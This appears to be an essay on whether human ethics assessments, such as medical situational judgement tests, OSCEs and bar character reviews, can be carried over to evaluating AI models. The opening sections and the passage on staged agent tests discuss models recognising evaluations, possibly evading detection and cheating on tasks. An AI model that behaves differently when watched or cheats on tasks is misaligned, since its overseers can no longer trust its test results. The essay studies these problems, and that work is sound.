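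Test awareness, which is an AI system's recognition that it is being evaluated, also weakens extrapolation from test results. Students know when they are being examined too, but this does little harm to a test of knowledge, because recognising a test doesn't give them knowledge they lack. It does more harm to a test of conduct. If an assessor plants an opportunity to cheat and the candidate realises it was planted, the assessor learns little about how the candidate would behave outside the test.

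There is now a good deal of evidence that leading models notice signs that they are being tested. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model, in the reasoning it writes before an answer, considers how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted and discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was under evaluation. Because of such signs, an assessor can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test would continue outside it. They don't prove that the model acts differently when nobody is testing it, since a conscientious nurse may also recognise an inspector and carry on as before.

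After its work on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the independent evaluator METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies. A cleaner record is normally better evidence of good conduct, but METR reasoned that the models could have learned to evade detection. It thinks that evaluators can distinguish better conduct from evasion only with deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a conventional test before release does not provide. OpenAI also noted in the GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

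A pass mark that is sensible for one doctor may also be far too low for a model with the same error rate. A doctor who mishandles one in a hundred cases of a certain kind will do so a few times a month, among colleagues who may notice. A model with that error rate across a million such conversations a day will make the mistake ten thousand times a day, after a single decision by the developer to release it.

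### Tests that look for the right reasons

In a roadmap published in *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, Joshua May and others argue that developers should test models for moral competence as well as moral performance, and they identify three obstacles.

They call the first the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Their remedy is adversarial testing, with new cases in which the familiar-looking answer is wrong. In *Moral evaluations*, a Stanford lecture on the paper, Moore and Gottlieb give a pair of cases that show how this can work. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile, and his father offers to help. In one version the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. Both versions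 involve the same people and hint at incest, so a model that has only learned to associate such stories with condemnation will probably condemn both, while one that takes deception and consent into account will treat them differently.

The second obstacle is that many moral and non-moral considerations interact in a single decision. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but most people excuse a lie that protects a surprise party. The day of the week would not affect their judgment. Haas and colleagues propose writing each case with replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not, and checking that the verdict changes only when the relevant ones do. An examiner could have caught the medical student who relied on the software log by adding to the case that the software was down.

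They would also vary the wording and format, because earlier researchers had found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it asked for multiple choice or a short free reply, according to UAB Reporter. Somebody must still decide which details are morally relevant, which brings back a little of the credentials problem. The problem is small if it is obvious whether each detail matters, as with consent and the day of the week.

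Moral pluralism is the third obstacle, and test design cannot remove it. Customs and norms differ between cultures and between areas of life. The General Medical Council can avoid most of this difficulty by examining British students on a British code, but a single AI model may advise families in both Lagos and Oslo. Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. That effort would have to decide who speaks for a culture when its members disagree.

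Most existing evaluations do much less than this. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that assessed the ethical competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, often the opinions of paid online workers. Sixty-six used fixed sets of cases, which are easily contaminated. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

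About half the papers asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the justification had led to the verdict. The distinction between performance and competence depends on whether it did. The survey's searches ended in July 2025, so its totals leave out more recent work such as Libert and colleagues' simulations.

Snoswell and colleagues object most strongly to what they call moral packaging. Almost every test case was a short story in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and grading the last 1 per cent. Human ethics exams package their cases too, but examiners can rely on the abilities described above usually occurring together in people, which they can't assume of a model.

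The three authors would ask whether a model is reasonable, rather than whether its answers match reference answers. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, and the reasons it gives for them should be adequate and should be its real reasons. It should also treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. This approach is close to Rawls's, and they acknowledge the debt. Both approaches share the difficulty that assessors have to agree on the acceptable range.

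Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) make a different complaint in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*. They separate two tasks that evaluators often confuse. In the moral value problem, a model has to match what people care about. Given a question *q* and a population π, it must predict the distribution P(*j* | *q*, π) of the judgements *j* that the population would make. In the moral norm problem, a model is given a question and a moral theory *T*, and must produce a judgement and a justification that validly derives it from *T*'s principles and the relevant facts. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other.

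A questionnaire may show that a model gives great weight to avoiding harm, but it can't show what the model would conclude about sacrificing one patient to save five. Utilitarians and Kantians both care about harm, but utilitarians add up the harm to everyone, while Kantians refuse to use one person merely as a means even if that would reduce the total. Kierans and colleagues found that one published benchmark defined moral reasoning as applying principles to reach justified conclusions, but scored models on which values they expressed. In Kane's terms, its scores could not support the interpretation its makers had announced.

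Their distinction is useful, but a model could solve the norm problem without being morally competent. If a model can argue equally well from Kant and from Mill, it has shown skill with moral theories, but we still don't know which considerations it will act on. Many good doctors would do badly at the task because they have never derived a decision from a moral theory.

### Whether to use human tests at all

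Some researchers conclude that evaluators should stop giving models human tests. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead.

Their technical argument concerns measurement invariance, the requirement that a test work in the same way for different groups. They start from a simple model of a test question:

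*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here *X*ᵢ is a candidate's score on question *i*, and ξ is the trait that the test is meant to measure. The term αᵢ is a baseline for the question, and εᵢ is noise. The loading λᵢ says how strongly the score depends on the trait. The test is invariant with respect to a group *g* if

*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*)

where *F* is the distribution of scores. In words, people with the same amount of the trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose that strong students do well on the overdose question and weak ones badly, while every model does well because the answer was in its training data. The loading is then high for students and near zero for models, and 90 per cent means something different for each.

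A model can get a typical human score on a personality questionnaire even when its answers hardly depend on the questions. These questionnaires often score some statements in reverse, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" and agreeing with "I am quiet" cancel out. A model that ticks the same box every time therefore scores near the middle of the scale, close to the human average. A researcher could then wrongly report that the model has a typical human personality.

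Sühr and colleagues also warn of false certification. They cite the publicity over models that took the bar examination, and a Wyoming case in which a federal judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The Wyoming case illustrates how abilities that usually go together in people can occur separately in an AI system. Bar examiners have little need to test whether candidates fabricate precedents, because a person who knows enough law to pass seldom does so by accident. The case doesn't show, however, that examination results misled the lawyers.

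*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already pointed out that developers who can see the tasks in an intelligence test made for humans can solve them themselves and write the solutions into the program. It proposed using the methods of human testing to build new tests.

Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that tests can rank models usefully even when nobody is sure what the scores mean. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking did not. However, Sühr and colleagues argue that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which rules out broad comparisons between models and people. Results with human questionnaires have also varied. Jung and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a personality test was reliable and valid for eight of 18 models, although the researchers had created the sample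 by assigning the models random personas.

New tests lack an established standard for a good score. Kierans's team admit that they don't know what a good score on their argument test would be, because no human experts have taken it. A licensing examination has a pass mark, decades of results and a public that roughly understands what passing means. It also seems reasonable to use the examination as a first screen. If a model fails an ethics paper, and the format was not to blame, then it lacks something that every new doctor has, and a hospital can reject it on that basis. If it passes, the hospital has a reason to give it harder tests. The objection of Sühr and colleagues applies fully only to someone who stops at the pass and treats it as they would a student's.

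### Questions for other human practices

Character reviews, peer opinion, panels and supervised practice rely on the same four inferences, even though nobody sits a paper. Anyone who wants to use one of them on an AI system needs answers to these questions:

1. What does the assessor record, and would a good performance in an unfamiliar form get credit for it?
2. Could the candidate have met the cases before, and would the result survive a change of wording, format or assessor?
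3. How well does the practice forecast the later conduct of people, given how rare serious misconduct is?
4. Which abilities and motives does the practice take for granted because nearly every human candidate has them, and does the AI system have them?
5. Can the candidate tell that someone is assessing it, and does its behaviour depend on that?
6. How many later decisions will rest on this one, and how quickly could someone reverse it?

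## Ethics examinations: written cases and staged encounters

Medical schools test students on ethics with multiple-choice questions, with written cases in which students judge possible responses, and with staged encounters in which a student talks to an actor while an examiner watches. The staged encounter is the most like a doctor's work, but it costs the most to run and its scores are the least consistent, so schools generally use a mixture of these methods.

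Multiple-choice questions suit points that the law or the professional code has settled. A question might describe an adult who understands the risks and refuses a blood transfusion, then list five things the doctor could do, only one of them lawful. A machine can mark the answers, and a student can answer dozens in an hour. A right answer shows the student knows the rule. *Evaluating professionalism in medical undergraduates using selected response questions* makes only a modest case for such questions, arguing that knowing the ethical course of action is a prerequisite for intending to take it, though not evidence of that intention. Deans, Moorlock and Trimble (2024), in *The medical licensing assessment will fall short*, argue that Britain's licensing assessment is unlikely to measure graduates' ethical values and real behaviour adequately.

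### A situational judgement item, from case to score

In a situational judgement test, candidates rank or rate several responses to a workplace case, and their marks depend on how closely they agree with a panel of experts. British medical students have taken up to three of these tests. *Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training* (Sahota, Tiffin and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail. The developers collected difficult situations in workshops or interviews, wrote possible responses, and had experts agree on how appropriate each response was. Questions about what a doctor *should* do mainly test knowledge, while answers about what the candidate *would* do depend more on the candidate's attitudes.

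Suppose an item describes a new doctor who reads in a patient's notes that a colleague, also a friend, measured the patient's blood pressure at four o'clock. The patient says nobody has seen her since lunch. Students must rank five responses from most to least appropriate. Each response earns four marks if the student ranks it where the experts did, and one mark fewer for each place it is away from their ranking.

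| Response | Experts' rank | Anna's rank | Anna's marks | Ben's rank | Ben's marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the blood pressure now, then ask the colleague about the entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Tell the senior doctor on the ward what the patient said | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mention it to the colleague tomorrow | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Ask the other junior doctors whether he has done this before | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
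| Say nothing, because the patient looks well | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (out of 20) | | | 16 | | 12 |

Ben ranks saying nothing as the best response and still scores 12, or 60 per cent. A student who ranked the responses at random would average the same score, so a pass mark of 50 per cent on a test like this would let through people who were guessing.

Many examination boards set the pass mark by a method named after the American psychologist William Angoff. Several judges who know the work picture a student who is only just fit to practise, and each estimates what that student would score on each item. The board averages the estimates for each item and adds up the averages to get the pass mark. If three judges estimate 15, 16 and 17 for the blood-pressure item, for example, it adds 16 to the pass mark. In a staged encounter, examiners often fill in a checklist and also give an overall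 verdict of fail, borderline or pass, and the board sets the pass mark at the average checklist score of the borderline candidates. With either method, the pass mark depends on the judges' idea of a barely adequate doctor. The judges have usually taught a few such doctors, but nobody has comparable experience of barely adequate AI systems.

The choice of scoring rule can change how reliable a test appears. In *Developing a Situational Judgement Test to Assess Clinical Judgement*, Rei, Dupper and colleagues (2024) gave thirty cases to 142 final-year students in California. Two experts had ranked five responses to each case, and the students were asked to pick the best one. The researchers scored the same answers in five ways and calculated the internal consistency of each, which measures how similarly the items rank the students and has a maximum of 1. When they counted either of the experts'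 top two responses as right, internal consistency was 0.39. It rose to 0.85 when they squared the distance between the student's choice and the experts' favourite, so that students lost one point for choosing the second-best response and sixteen for choosing the worst.

The higher figure may overstate the test's internal consistency. Under the squared rule, a blank answer apparently lost the student 25 points, so one or two students who skipped many questions could have produced much of the measured consistency. Internal consistency also differed greatly between the two year groups, at 0.84 and 0.19 under the original scoring.

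The answer key can also be wrong. In one of the thirty cases, 91 per cent of the students chose the response that the experts ranked third, and none chose the one the experts ranked first. In another, two thirds chose the experts' second-worst response. Perhaps the students shared a misconception, or the two experts did. A larger panel would make an eccentric key less likely, but would not help if the whole profession were mistaken.

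### Actors and checklists

An objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, is a circuit of short staged encounters, called stations, in which an observer scores each performance. According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, an overview of examinations in German-speaking countries, Harden developed the format in the 1970s to test clinical skills. Singer, Cohen and colleagues later developed two ten-minute ethics stations, described in *The ethics objective structured clinical examination* (1993). In one, a daughter asks the doctor for a do-not-resuscitate order for her mother, who can decide for herself and doesn't know about the request. In the other, an elderly woman with heart failure asks not to be put back on a breathing tube if she gets worse.

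In *Professionalism and Ethics*, Waltz, Davis and colleagues (2020) describe an examination of this kind that they built for doctors training in paediatrics. Its four stations are based on cases that earlier trainees had found hard. At each station, the trainee reads a note on the door, spends about ten minutes with an actor playing a parent or an adolescent patient, and then gets five minutes of feedback from a senior doctor who watched from out of sight. The actors have no fixed lines. A trainer tells them the background and the range of things trainees usually say, and they rehearse.

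The observer marks each behaviour on a checklist yes or no, with no credit for one that is only partly carried out. Waltz and colleagues chose cases without a correct answer and wrote the checklists to allow different approaches. Most trainees found the blood transfusion case hardest, and some struggled to balance their professional duty against a parent's religious beliefs. An observer can check whether a trainee found out what the parent believed and explained the danger honestly, without deciding whose view should prevail. This resembles Rawls's approach, which assesses the person making the judgment and leaves the verdict open.

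All 17 trainees called the cases realistic, and 15 considered the assessment method appropriate or objective. This suggests that doctors will accept it, but Waltz and colleagues did not compare the scores with how the trainees later behaved on a ward.

The staging may also lead candidates to perform for the examiner. *‘Why didn’t they see my scars?’* takes its title from a woman who played a patient in an OSCE and had two obvious abdominal scars, each more than ten centimetres long. One student after another examined her and said she had none. They had apparently learned what to say during a good examination and were reciting it. In the same way, a student at an ethics station can say "this must be very hard for you" because the checklist rewards it.

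### Why one case says little about the next

In *Performance-based assessment of clinical ethics using an objective structured clinical examination* (1996), Singer's group tested 88 final-year volunteers from Ontario's five medical schools at four stations, all about forgoing life-sustaining treatment. The more basic problem was that a student who did well at one station was hardly more likely than anyone else to do well at the next. The average correlation between stations was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the reliability of the whole examination was 0.28.

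Testers call this case specificity. A student whose own family kept a similar secret may handle the daughter's request well but, having never thought about breathing tubes, do badly with the elderly woman. The actor, the observer and the student's nerves also vary from room to room.

The cure is more cases, and a formula shows how many. Suppose students' marks on a single case have a variance of 1. A share *r* of that variance comes from stable differences between the students, and the rest, 1 − *r*, comes from the particular case, the observer and luck. Now add up each student's marks on *k* cases. A better student tends to gain on every case, so the variance due to stable differences grows to *k*²*r*. The other influences partly cancel out, and their variance grows only to *k*(1 − *r*). Reliability is the stable part as a share of the total:

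reliability = *k*²*r* / (*k*²*r* + *k*(1 − *r*)) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability rises as cases are added to a test. If one case has a reliability of 0.10, then 36 cases give 3.6 / (1 + 3.5) = 3.6 / 4.5 = 0.80, a common target for pass-fail examinations. The gains shrink as the test grows. Four cases give 0.31 and nine give 0.50, but going from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 45 more cases.

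The formula puts the reliability of a single station in the Ontario results at about 0.09. The researchers calculated that they would need 41 stations, or almost seven hours of testing, to reach 0.80. (An *r* of 0.07, the reported average correlation, would call for more than fifty.) They concluded that an ethics OSCE could not be used on its own to decide who passes, though it held promise for teaching. Singer, Robb and colleagues tried a six-station version on 66 students and 33 qualified doctors in training. Their paper, *Evaluation of a multicenter ethics objective structured clinical examination*, reports an internal consistency of 0.46, which implies that reaching 0.80 would take about 28 stations.

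Performance in other clinical skills can depend just as much on the case. *Reliability and validity of an objective structured clinical examination* reported a reliability of only 0.40 from 17 patients in a general examination of hospital doctors, but the German-language overview found that little more than ten stations can give good reliability.

An examination can have low reliability even when it is marked well, because reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. When candidates are nearly equal in competence, that share is small. Final-year medical students may well be similar, since they have come through years of selection and the same sort of teaching. If so, the Ontario examination was a bad way to rank them, but it might still have caught a student who was far worse than the rest.

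### Scores and later conduct

A written test deals with case specificity by including more cases. The 26-minute test that British applicants take before medical school has 69 questions on about 22 situations. Britain also has unusually complete records for checking whether a good score predicts good behaviour.

In *Situational judgement test performance and subsequent misconduct in medical students*, Tiffin, Sanger and colleagues (2022) followed 6,910 students who had sat the admissions test in 2013, its first year. Only two medical schools used the scores that year, and only lightly, so the sample included many low scorers. Their schools later disciplined 210 of the 6,910 students, about 3 per cent. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 20 per cent lower odds of discipline, and the association persisted after the researchers allowed for school grades and the cognitive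 part of the test.

The effect is real but small. It would reduce a 3 per cent risk to about 2.4 per cent. In a random pair of students, one who had been disciplined and one who had not, the disciplined student would have the lower score 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Tiffin and colleagues also estimated that if schools rejected everyone in the lowest of the test's four bands, they would keep out 145 people likely to face discipline and 1,380 who were not. They found no score below which the risk rose sharply, and so no natural place for a pass mark.

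The evidence on qualified doctors is weaker. *Is Academic Attainment or Situational Judgment Test Performance in Medical School Associated* (2021) covered 34,865 doctors who took a different situational judgement test in their final year of medical school and started work in Britain between 2014 and 2018. Only 65 faced disciplinary action in their first five years, and test scores showed no statistically significant link with discipline. With so few cases, the plausible range for each standard deviation increase in score ran from a 38 per cent lower risk of discipline to a 13 per cent higher one, which includes an effect as large as the one Tiffin and colleagues found.

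Academic marks predicted misconduct better than a test written to measure professional attributes. Each standard deviation increase in academic performance roughly halved the risk of discipline. Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, found a similar link with the examinations that doctors take after qualifying. One plausible explanation is conscientiousness, since people who revise thoroughly may also answer letters, keep proper notes and turn up on time.

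Sahota and colleagues compared three situational judgement tests taken by the same 705 students at Nottingham, about 65 of whom had at least one recorded lapse in professionalism. The admissions test did not predict lapses to a statistically significant degree. The final-year test did, but not after the researchers allowed for academic and cognitive results. Only the medical school's own test, taken in the second year, independently predicted lapses. Each standard deviation increase in its score was associated with 32 per cent lower odds of a lapse. Its internal consistency was 0.52 to 0.54, compared with more than 0.80 for each of the two national tests. It may still have predicted lapses better than they did because it followed what the school had taught about professional conduct and depended less on general cognitive ability.

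Two details temper that result. Most of the students with lapses had fallen short in "knowledge, skills and development", which includes many failings that few people would call immoral. Also, only one researcher decided which reports counted as lapses, although without seeing the scores.

Coaching may explain why the admissions test did worse here than in the national study. Sahota and colleagues cite evidence that practice can raise scores by half a standard deviation. In their own data, the 2013 version, which few people could have practised for, was more strongly linked to lapses than later versions, although there were too few lapses to be very confident of this. A test of this kind may measure judgement less well as candidates learn which answers score well.

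*Professionalism and Empathy Assessment in Undergraduate Medical Students* (Rejjal, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that different methods agreed only weakly. For instance, students who describe themselves as empathetic don't reliably strike patients that way. Rejjal concludes that the methods measure related but different things, and that schools should combine many small assessments over time. The review has a single author and summarizes very different studies in words, so it is better evidence of the general pattern than of any particular figure.

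Weak agreement could also come from unreliable tests. Random error multiplies the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so two four-station examinations, each with a reliability of 0.28, would be expected to correlate at no more than 0.28 even if they measured the same thing. At Nottingham, the school's own test and the final-year test correlated at 0.25. A rough correction for their unreliability raises this only to about 0.37, which supports Rejjal's view that such tests largely measure different things.

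### Why Britain dropped its test for new doctors

Until 2023, every final-year medical student applying to Britain's two-year programme for new doctors sat the situational judgement test from the 2021 study, which had 75 cases and lasted 140 minutes. The UK Foundation Programme, which runs the scheme, added the result to a score for academic performance and gave applicants with higher totals first choice of where to work. The test therefore mainly ranked people who had nearly all shown that they were fit to start, although panels also reviewed the few very low scorers.

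The programme reconsidered this mostly because of concerns about fairness and stress. Students and medical schools complained about the workload, and some groups of students did worse on the test than others. *Time for preference-informed foundation allocation?* (2022) reported that British students from ethnic minorities scored significantly lower than white students throughout 2013–2020. It also argued that the system sent lower-ranked students, who often needed more support, to the regions where posts were hardest to fill.

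Since the 2024 intake, a computer has ranked applicants without using any measure of merit, and an algorithm has then allocated places so that as many as possible get their first choice. The UK Foundation Programme's modelling had suggested that 79 per cent would get their first choice, up from 74 per cent. Around two thirds of the medical students who responded to the consultation had supported a change, according to the *Foundation programme allocation system survey* by the BMA, the doctors' union. The programme kept the test for recruitment to separate second-year posts.

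The programme did not give weak prediction of misconduct as a reason for dropping the test, and its consultation acknowledged a disadvantage for safety. The review of very low scorers had found "a very small number of possible patient safety concerns", and the new system has no equivalent review. Sahota and colleagues want policymakers to consider bringing back a test of this kind before students qualify. Their proposal has some merit for identifying very low scorers, but a school could screen for them without ranking everyone else.

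### AI systems and written cases

An AI system can sit a thousand cases in an afternoon, so the seven hours that were too much for the Ontario examiners are not a problem. If each case has a reliability of 0.10, a thousand cases together have a reliability of 0.99. But the cases have to differ in more than wording. Forty rewordings of the daughter's request show how a model responds to wording, but they are still one case. Case specificity seems to affect models as well as students. In Libert and colleagues' simulated jobs, doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another.

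Adding cases does much less to reduce doubt about whether scores predict real conduct. By the rule about random error, even an infinitely long version of the British admissions test would correlate with later discipline only about 8 to 22 per cent more strongly than the current test, depending on which published estimate of its reliability is correct, and the correlation would still be small. Most of the gap between score and conduct comes from what the test measures, which more cases of the same kind would not change.

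Early studies of AI systems often used very few cases. In 2023, Rashid, Skelly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Moral Competence Test, a psychological questionnaire (*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, 2024). The test has two dilemmas, one about a doctor and euthanasia and one about workers who break the law, and the candidate rates twelve arguments for and against each action. The score rises when someone rates arguments by their moral quality, whichever side they support. Over fifty runs each, GPT-3.5 averaged 19 and GPT-4 averaged 29, which the test's author would call medium. Each model's scores varied between runs by about as much as the two models differed. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and its fifty runs per model covered only two dilemmas.

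Kilov and colleagues examined moral reasoning in more detail, testing six models current in early 2025: GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 from Meta, and DeepSeek V3. Each model read a case, identified the morally relevant features, weighed their importance, gave a reason why each mattered, reached an overall judgement, and listed what further information would be useful.

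The first experiment used twelve cases from published collections. They included a doctor with enough medicine for only one of two dying patients and a reviewer deciding whether to criticize a sponsor's harmful product. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers selected the best human answer to each case. They then showed pairs of answers to 590 other members of the public, who chose the better one on each of the five tasks. A statistical model turned these choices into a score β for each candidate, with the human answers at zero. The chance that assessors prefer a model's answer to the human one is then

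P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o had the highest score for identifying relevant features, with β = 0.33, so assessors would prefer it about 58 per cent of the time. No model was significantly worse than the human answers on any task.

The second experiment used twelve new cases from a private collection of everyday stories. The researchers removed words that signal a moral problem, such as "steal" or "lie", and deliberately left in irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. A new group of 586 people compared the answers.

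| Task | Published cases: significantly different from the human answers | New cases with irrelevant detail: significantly different from the human answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying relevant features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
| Weighing them | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
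| Giving reasons | Better: GPT-4o | None |
| Reaching a judgement | Better: Llama 3.3 | None |
| Noticing missing information | Better: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed most. Its score for identifying relevant features fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means assessors would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time, down from 53. The models held up better at giving reasons and reaching a judgement. Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary test cases make models look more capable than they are, because the people who write the cases have already picked out what matters.

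That is probably right, but the experiment can't isolate the cause. Unlike the first set of cases, the second set buried the relevant facts, but it was also new, so the models may have done worse because they hadn't seen the cases in training. The human answers also came from different people in each experiment. Even in the second experiment, the answers from three of the six models, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3, were not significantly worse than the human answers on any task.

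The philosophers did no better than the members of the public. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't improve this kind of judgement, or perhaps the assessors, who had no special training, could not recognize better answers, which is the credentials problem again. The same doubt applies to the models' scores, since the assessors may have voted for fluent answers over more perceptive ones.

Developers have since replaced all six models, so the results are more useful for designing tests than for judging current systems. Newer studies have had mixed results. Leading models did well at listing relevant considerations in the 2026 study of marking guides, but some passages in Kierans's argument test distracted models, which suggests that extra text can still cause trouble. An assessor can easily test for this by writing each case twice, once as a tidy paragraph and once scattered through twenty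 pages of notes, and comparing the results. Medical schools could do the same. One of the ethics teachers who replied to Deckers wanted students to learn that situations can be morally problematic even if the students "did not see them that way", which a tidy examination case never tests.

### Staged tests of AI agents

The closest AI equivalent of the OSCE gives an agent a job in a simulated environment and records what it does, as Libert and colleagues did. An assessor could use the same method to measure how often agents cheat on their tasks. For example, across 25 scenarios, one agent might cheat in 1 per cent of its runs, two others in 4 and 8 per cent, and a fourth in 50 per cent.

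Chance seems to have outweighed the differences between the Ontario students, but it could hardly explain a gap between 1 and 50 per cent. Twenty-five scenarios would probably be enough to tell the best of these agents from the worst, but the order of the two in the middle could change with another 25.

An average can also hide case specificity. If an agent is run equally often on each of 25 scenarios, an overall cheating rate of 1 per cent could mean that it cheats rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats in a quarter of its runs on one scenario and never on the others. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario would want the separate figures.

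A staged test of an agent is in one respect more realistic than an OSCE, where everyone knows that the patient is an actor who isn't ill. An agent that edits files in a simulated office does much the same thing as it would in a real one, and an assessor can inspect the files afterwards instead of relying on an observer's impression. In Singer and colleagues' six-station examination, the median agreement between observers was 0.675, and the lowest was 0.30. But an agent may recognize that the test is staged, and a low cheating rate could then partly reflect how it behaves when examined, as with a student who has learned what the checklist rewards.

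Cheating is also a narrow part of moral competence. It is relatively easy to score because the agent either broke the task's rules or did not. The case of the daughter who wants a secret order about her mother is different because an honest and well-meaning doctor can still do badly by missing what the mother would want to know. A developer could stage that encounter for an AI system, with a second model playing the daughter and a checklist like the one Waltz and colleagues used, and repeat it with hundreds of different families.

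## Character reviews for entry to a profession

An ethics exam shows what candidates can do when they know an examiner is watching. A lawyer who borrows from a client's account has rarely forgotten the rule against it, and could probably explain the rule in an exam. Professions that handle other people's money and secrets therefore assess character as well as knowledge and skill. Character here means a lasting tendency to act in certain ways when other choices are available, such as telling the truth even when it harms one's own interests.

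Most applicants have never done the job, so reviewers infer how they would behave in it from what they have done elsewhere, such as whether they have paid their debts. Conduct during training or practice is more direct evidence, but there is little of it when someone applies. The American bar's character and fitness review is the best-studied example.

### From application to appeal

Suppose an applicant, Maya, stole a coat from a shop when she was 19 and paid a fine. She is now 27 and has finished law school. Besides passing the bar exam, she has to show that she is morally fit to practise. *The Other Bar Hurdle* (Gemignani, 2022) describes this requirement as lesser known but equally important.

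Maya begins with a form. Many states use one written by the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which had 36 pages and 45 questions when Levin (2023) described it in *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)*. She must state whether the police have ever cited, arrested or charged her, except in matters that a juvenile court resolved. She also gives her work history, her debts and six character references, and swears that it is all true. In Massachusetts, the application is a court filing, according to The Practice.

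Investigators then compare Maya's answers with what her law school and other sources report. The national guidance lists 13 kinds of conduct that should prompt further questions, including crimes like hers, abuse of the legal process and disobeying a court order. Maya will probably have to send the court papers and an explanation. If that doesn't satisfy the board, its members may interview her informally, and a few applicants go on to a formal hearing. Levin reports that 42 applicants in Arizona, or about 5 per cent, went through informal proceedings in 2021. Eleven had formal hearings, and the state refused one applicant.

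At a hearing the burden of proof is on Maya, so if the evidence leaves the board unsure, she loses. She can appeal to the state's courts, which have the final say on admission, but some states' courts defer heavily to the board. Georgia's supreme court upholds a refusal if there is "any evidence" to support it. Many unsuccessful applicants don't appeal, perhaps because they can reapply in a year or two and would rather not antagonise the people who will read the next application.

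Maya will very probably get her licence, since boards refuse very few applicants. The riskiest thing she could do is not mention the coat on the form.

### Why a lie on the form can count for more than the offence

The review concerns an applicant's *present* character, and a false answer would be more recent evidence of it than the theft. Maya's theft at 19 was eight years ago, but she would have given the false answer within the past few weeks, as an adult, under oath, to an arm of the court she hopes to practise in. A lie to the examiners also resembles the misconduct they most fear, a lawyer deceiving a judge or a client to avoid trouble. Judging candour also avoids much of the credentials problem, because examiners can compare a form with a court record without any moral theory, even if they may disagree about how much an old theft reveals about someone's character.

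California's supreme court put great weight on candour in *In re Glass* (2014). Stephen Glass had invented material for dozens of magazine articles in the 1990s, and later trained as a lawyer. The court unanimously refused to admit him, although he had been exposed about sixteen years earlier and many witnesses had vouched for his reform. One reason was that he had exaggerated, in an earlier application to the New York bar, how much he had helped the magazines identify his fabrications.

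Candour is harder to judge when the applicant has to give an account in person. Levin describes the case of Certion, an applicant whose case Georgia's supreme court decided in 2019. He had faced criminal charges, and at an informal interview he did not tell the board everything he had done, but at the later hearing he did. The hearing officer, a lawyer who also had a degree in social work, found him remorseful and rehabilitated, and thought he had been evasive at the interview out of nerves and shame. The full board decided that he had deliberately lied and refused him, and the court let the refusal stand. Both explanations fit the facts, and nothing in the documents showed which was right.

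Character reviews can also mistake forgetting for dishonesty. In 2016 Maryland's highest court refused a woman admission to the bar partly because she had left out a twenty-year-old felony theft charge. She had disclosed a second charge from the same events, and she was convicted of neither. People do forget old events, especially shameful ones, so a board that treats every omission as a lie will refuse some honest applicants. Boards also look for remorse, but judges disagree about what it looks like, and some see remorse in the same behavior that others see as a lack of it. This gives applicants who are good at appearing sorry an advantage over those who are sorry but don't show it well, much as a medical student can earn a mark at an ethics station for a sympathetic phrase.

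A board can penalize applicants for answering its questions honestly. Abby Padlock had been caught driving 114 pounds of marijuana to Wisconsin, and had given her law school too little detail about the case. When a board member asked her a direct question at her hearing, she admitted an earlier drug deal that nobody had prosecuted, and the board used the admission against her. Wisconsin's supreme court reversed the board's refusal to admit her to the bar in 2021, observing that expecting applicants to volunteer such things would put honest ones at a disadvantage.

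### Rhode's survey and Levin's return to it

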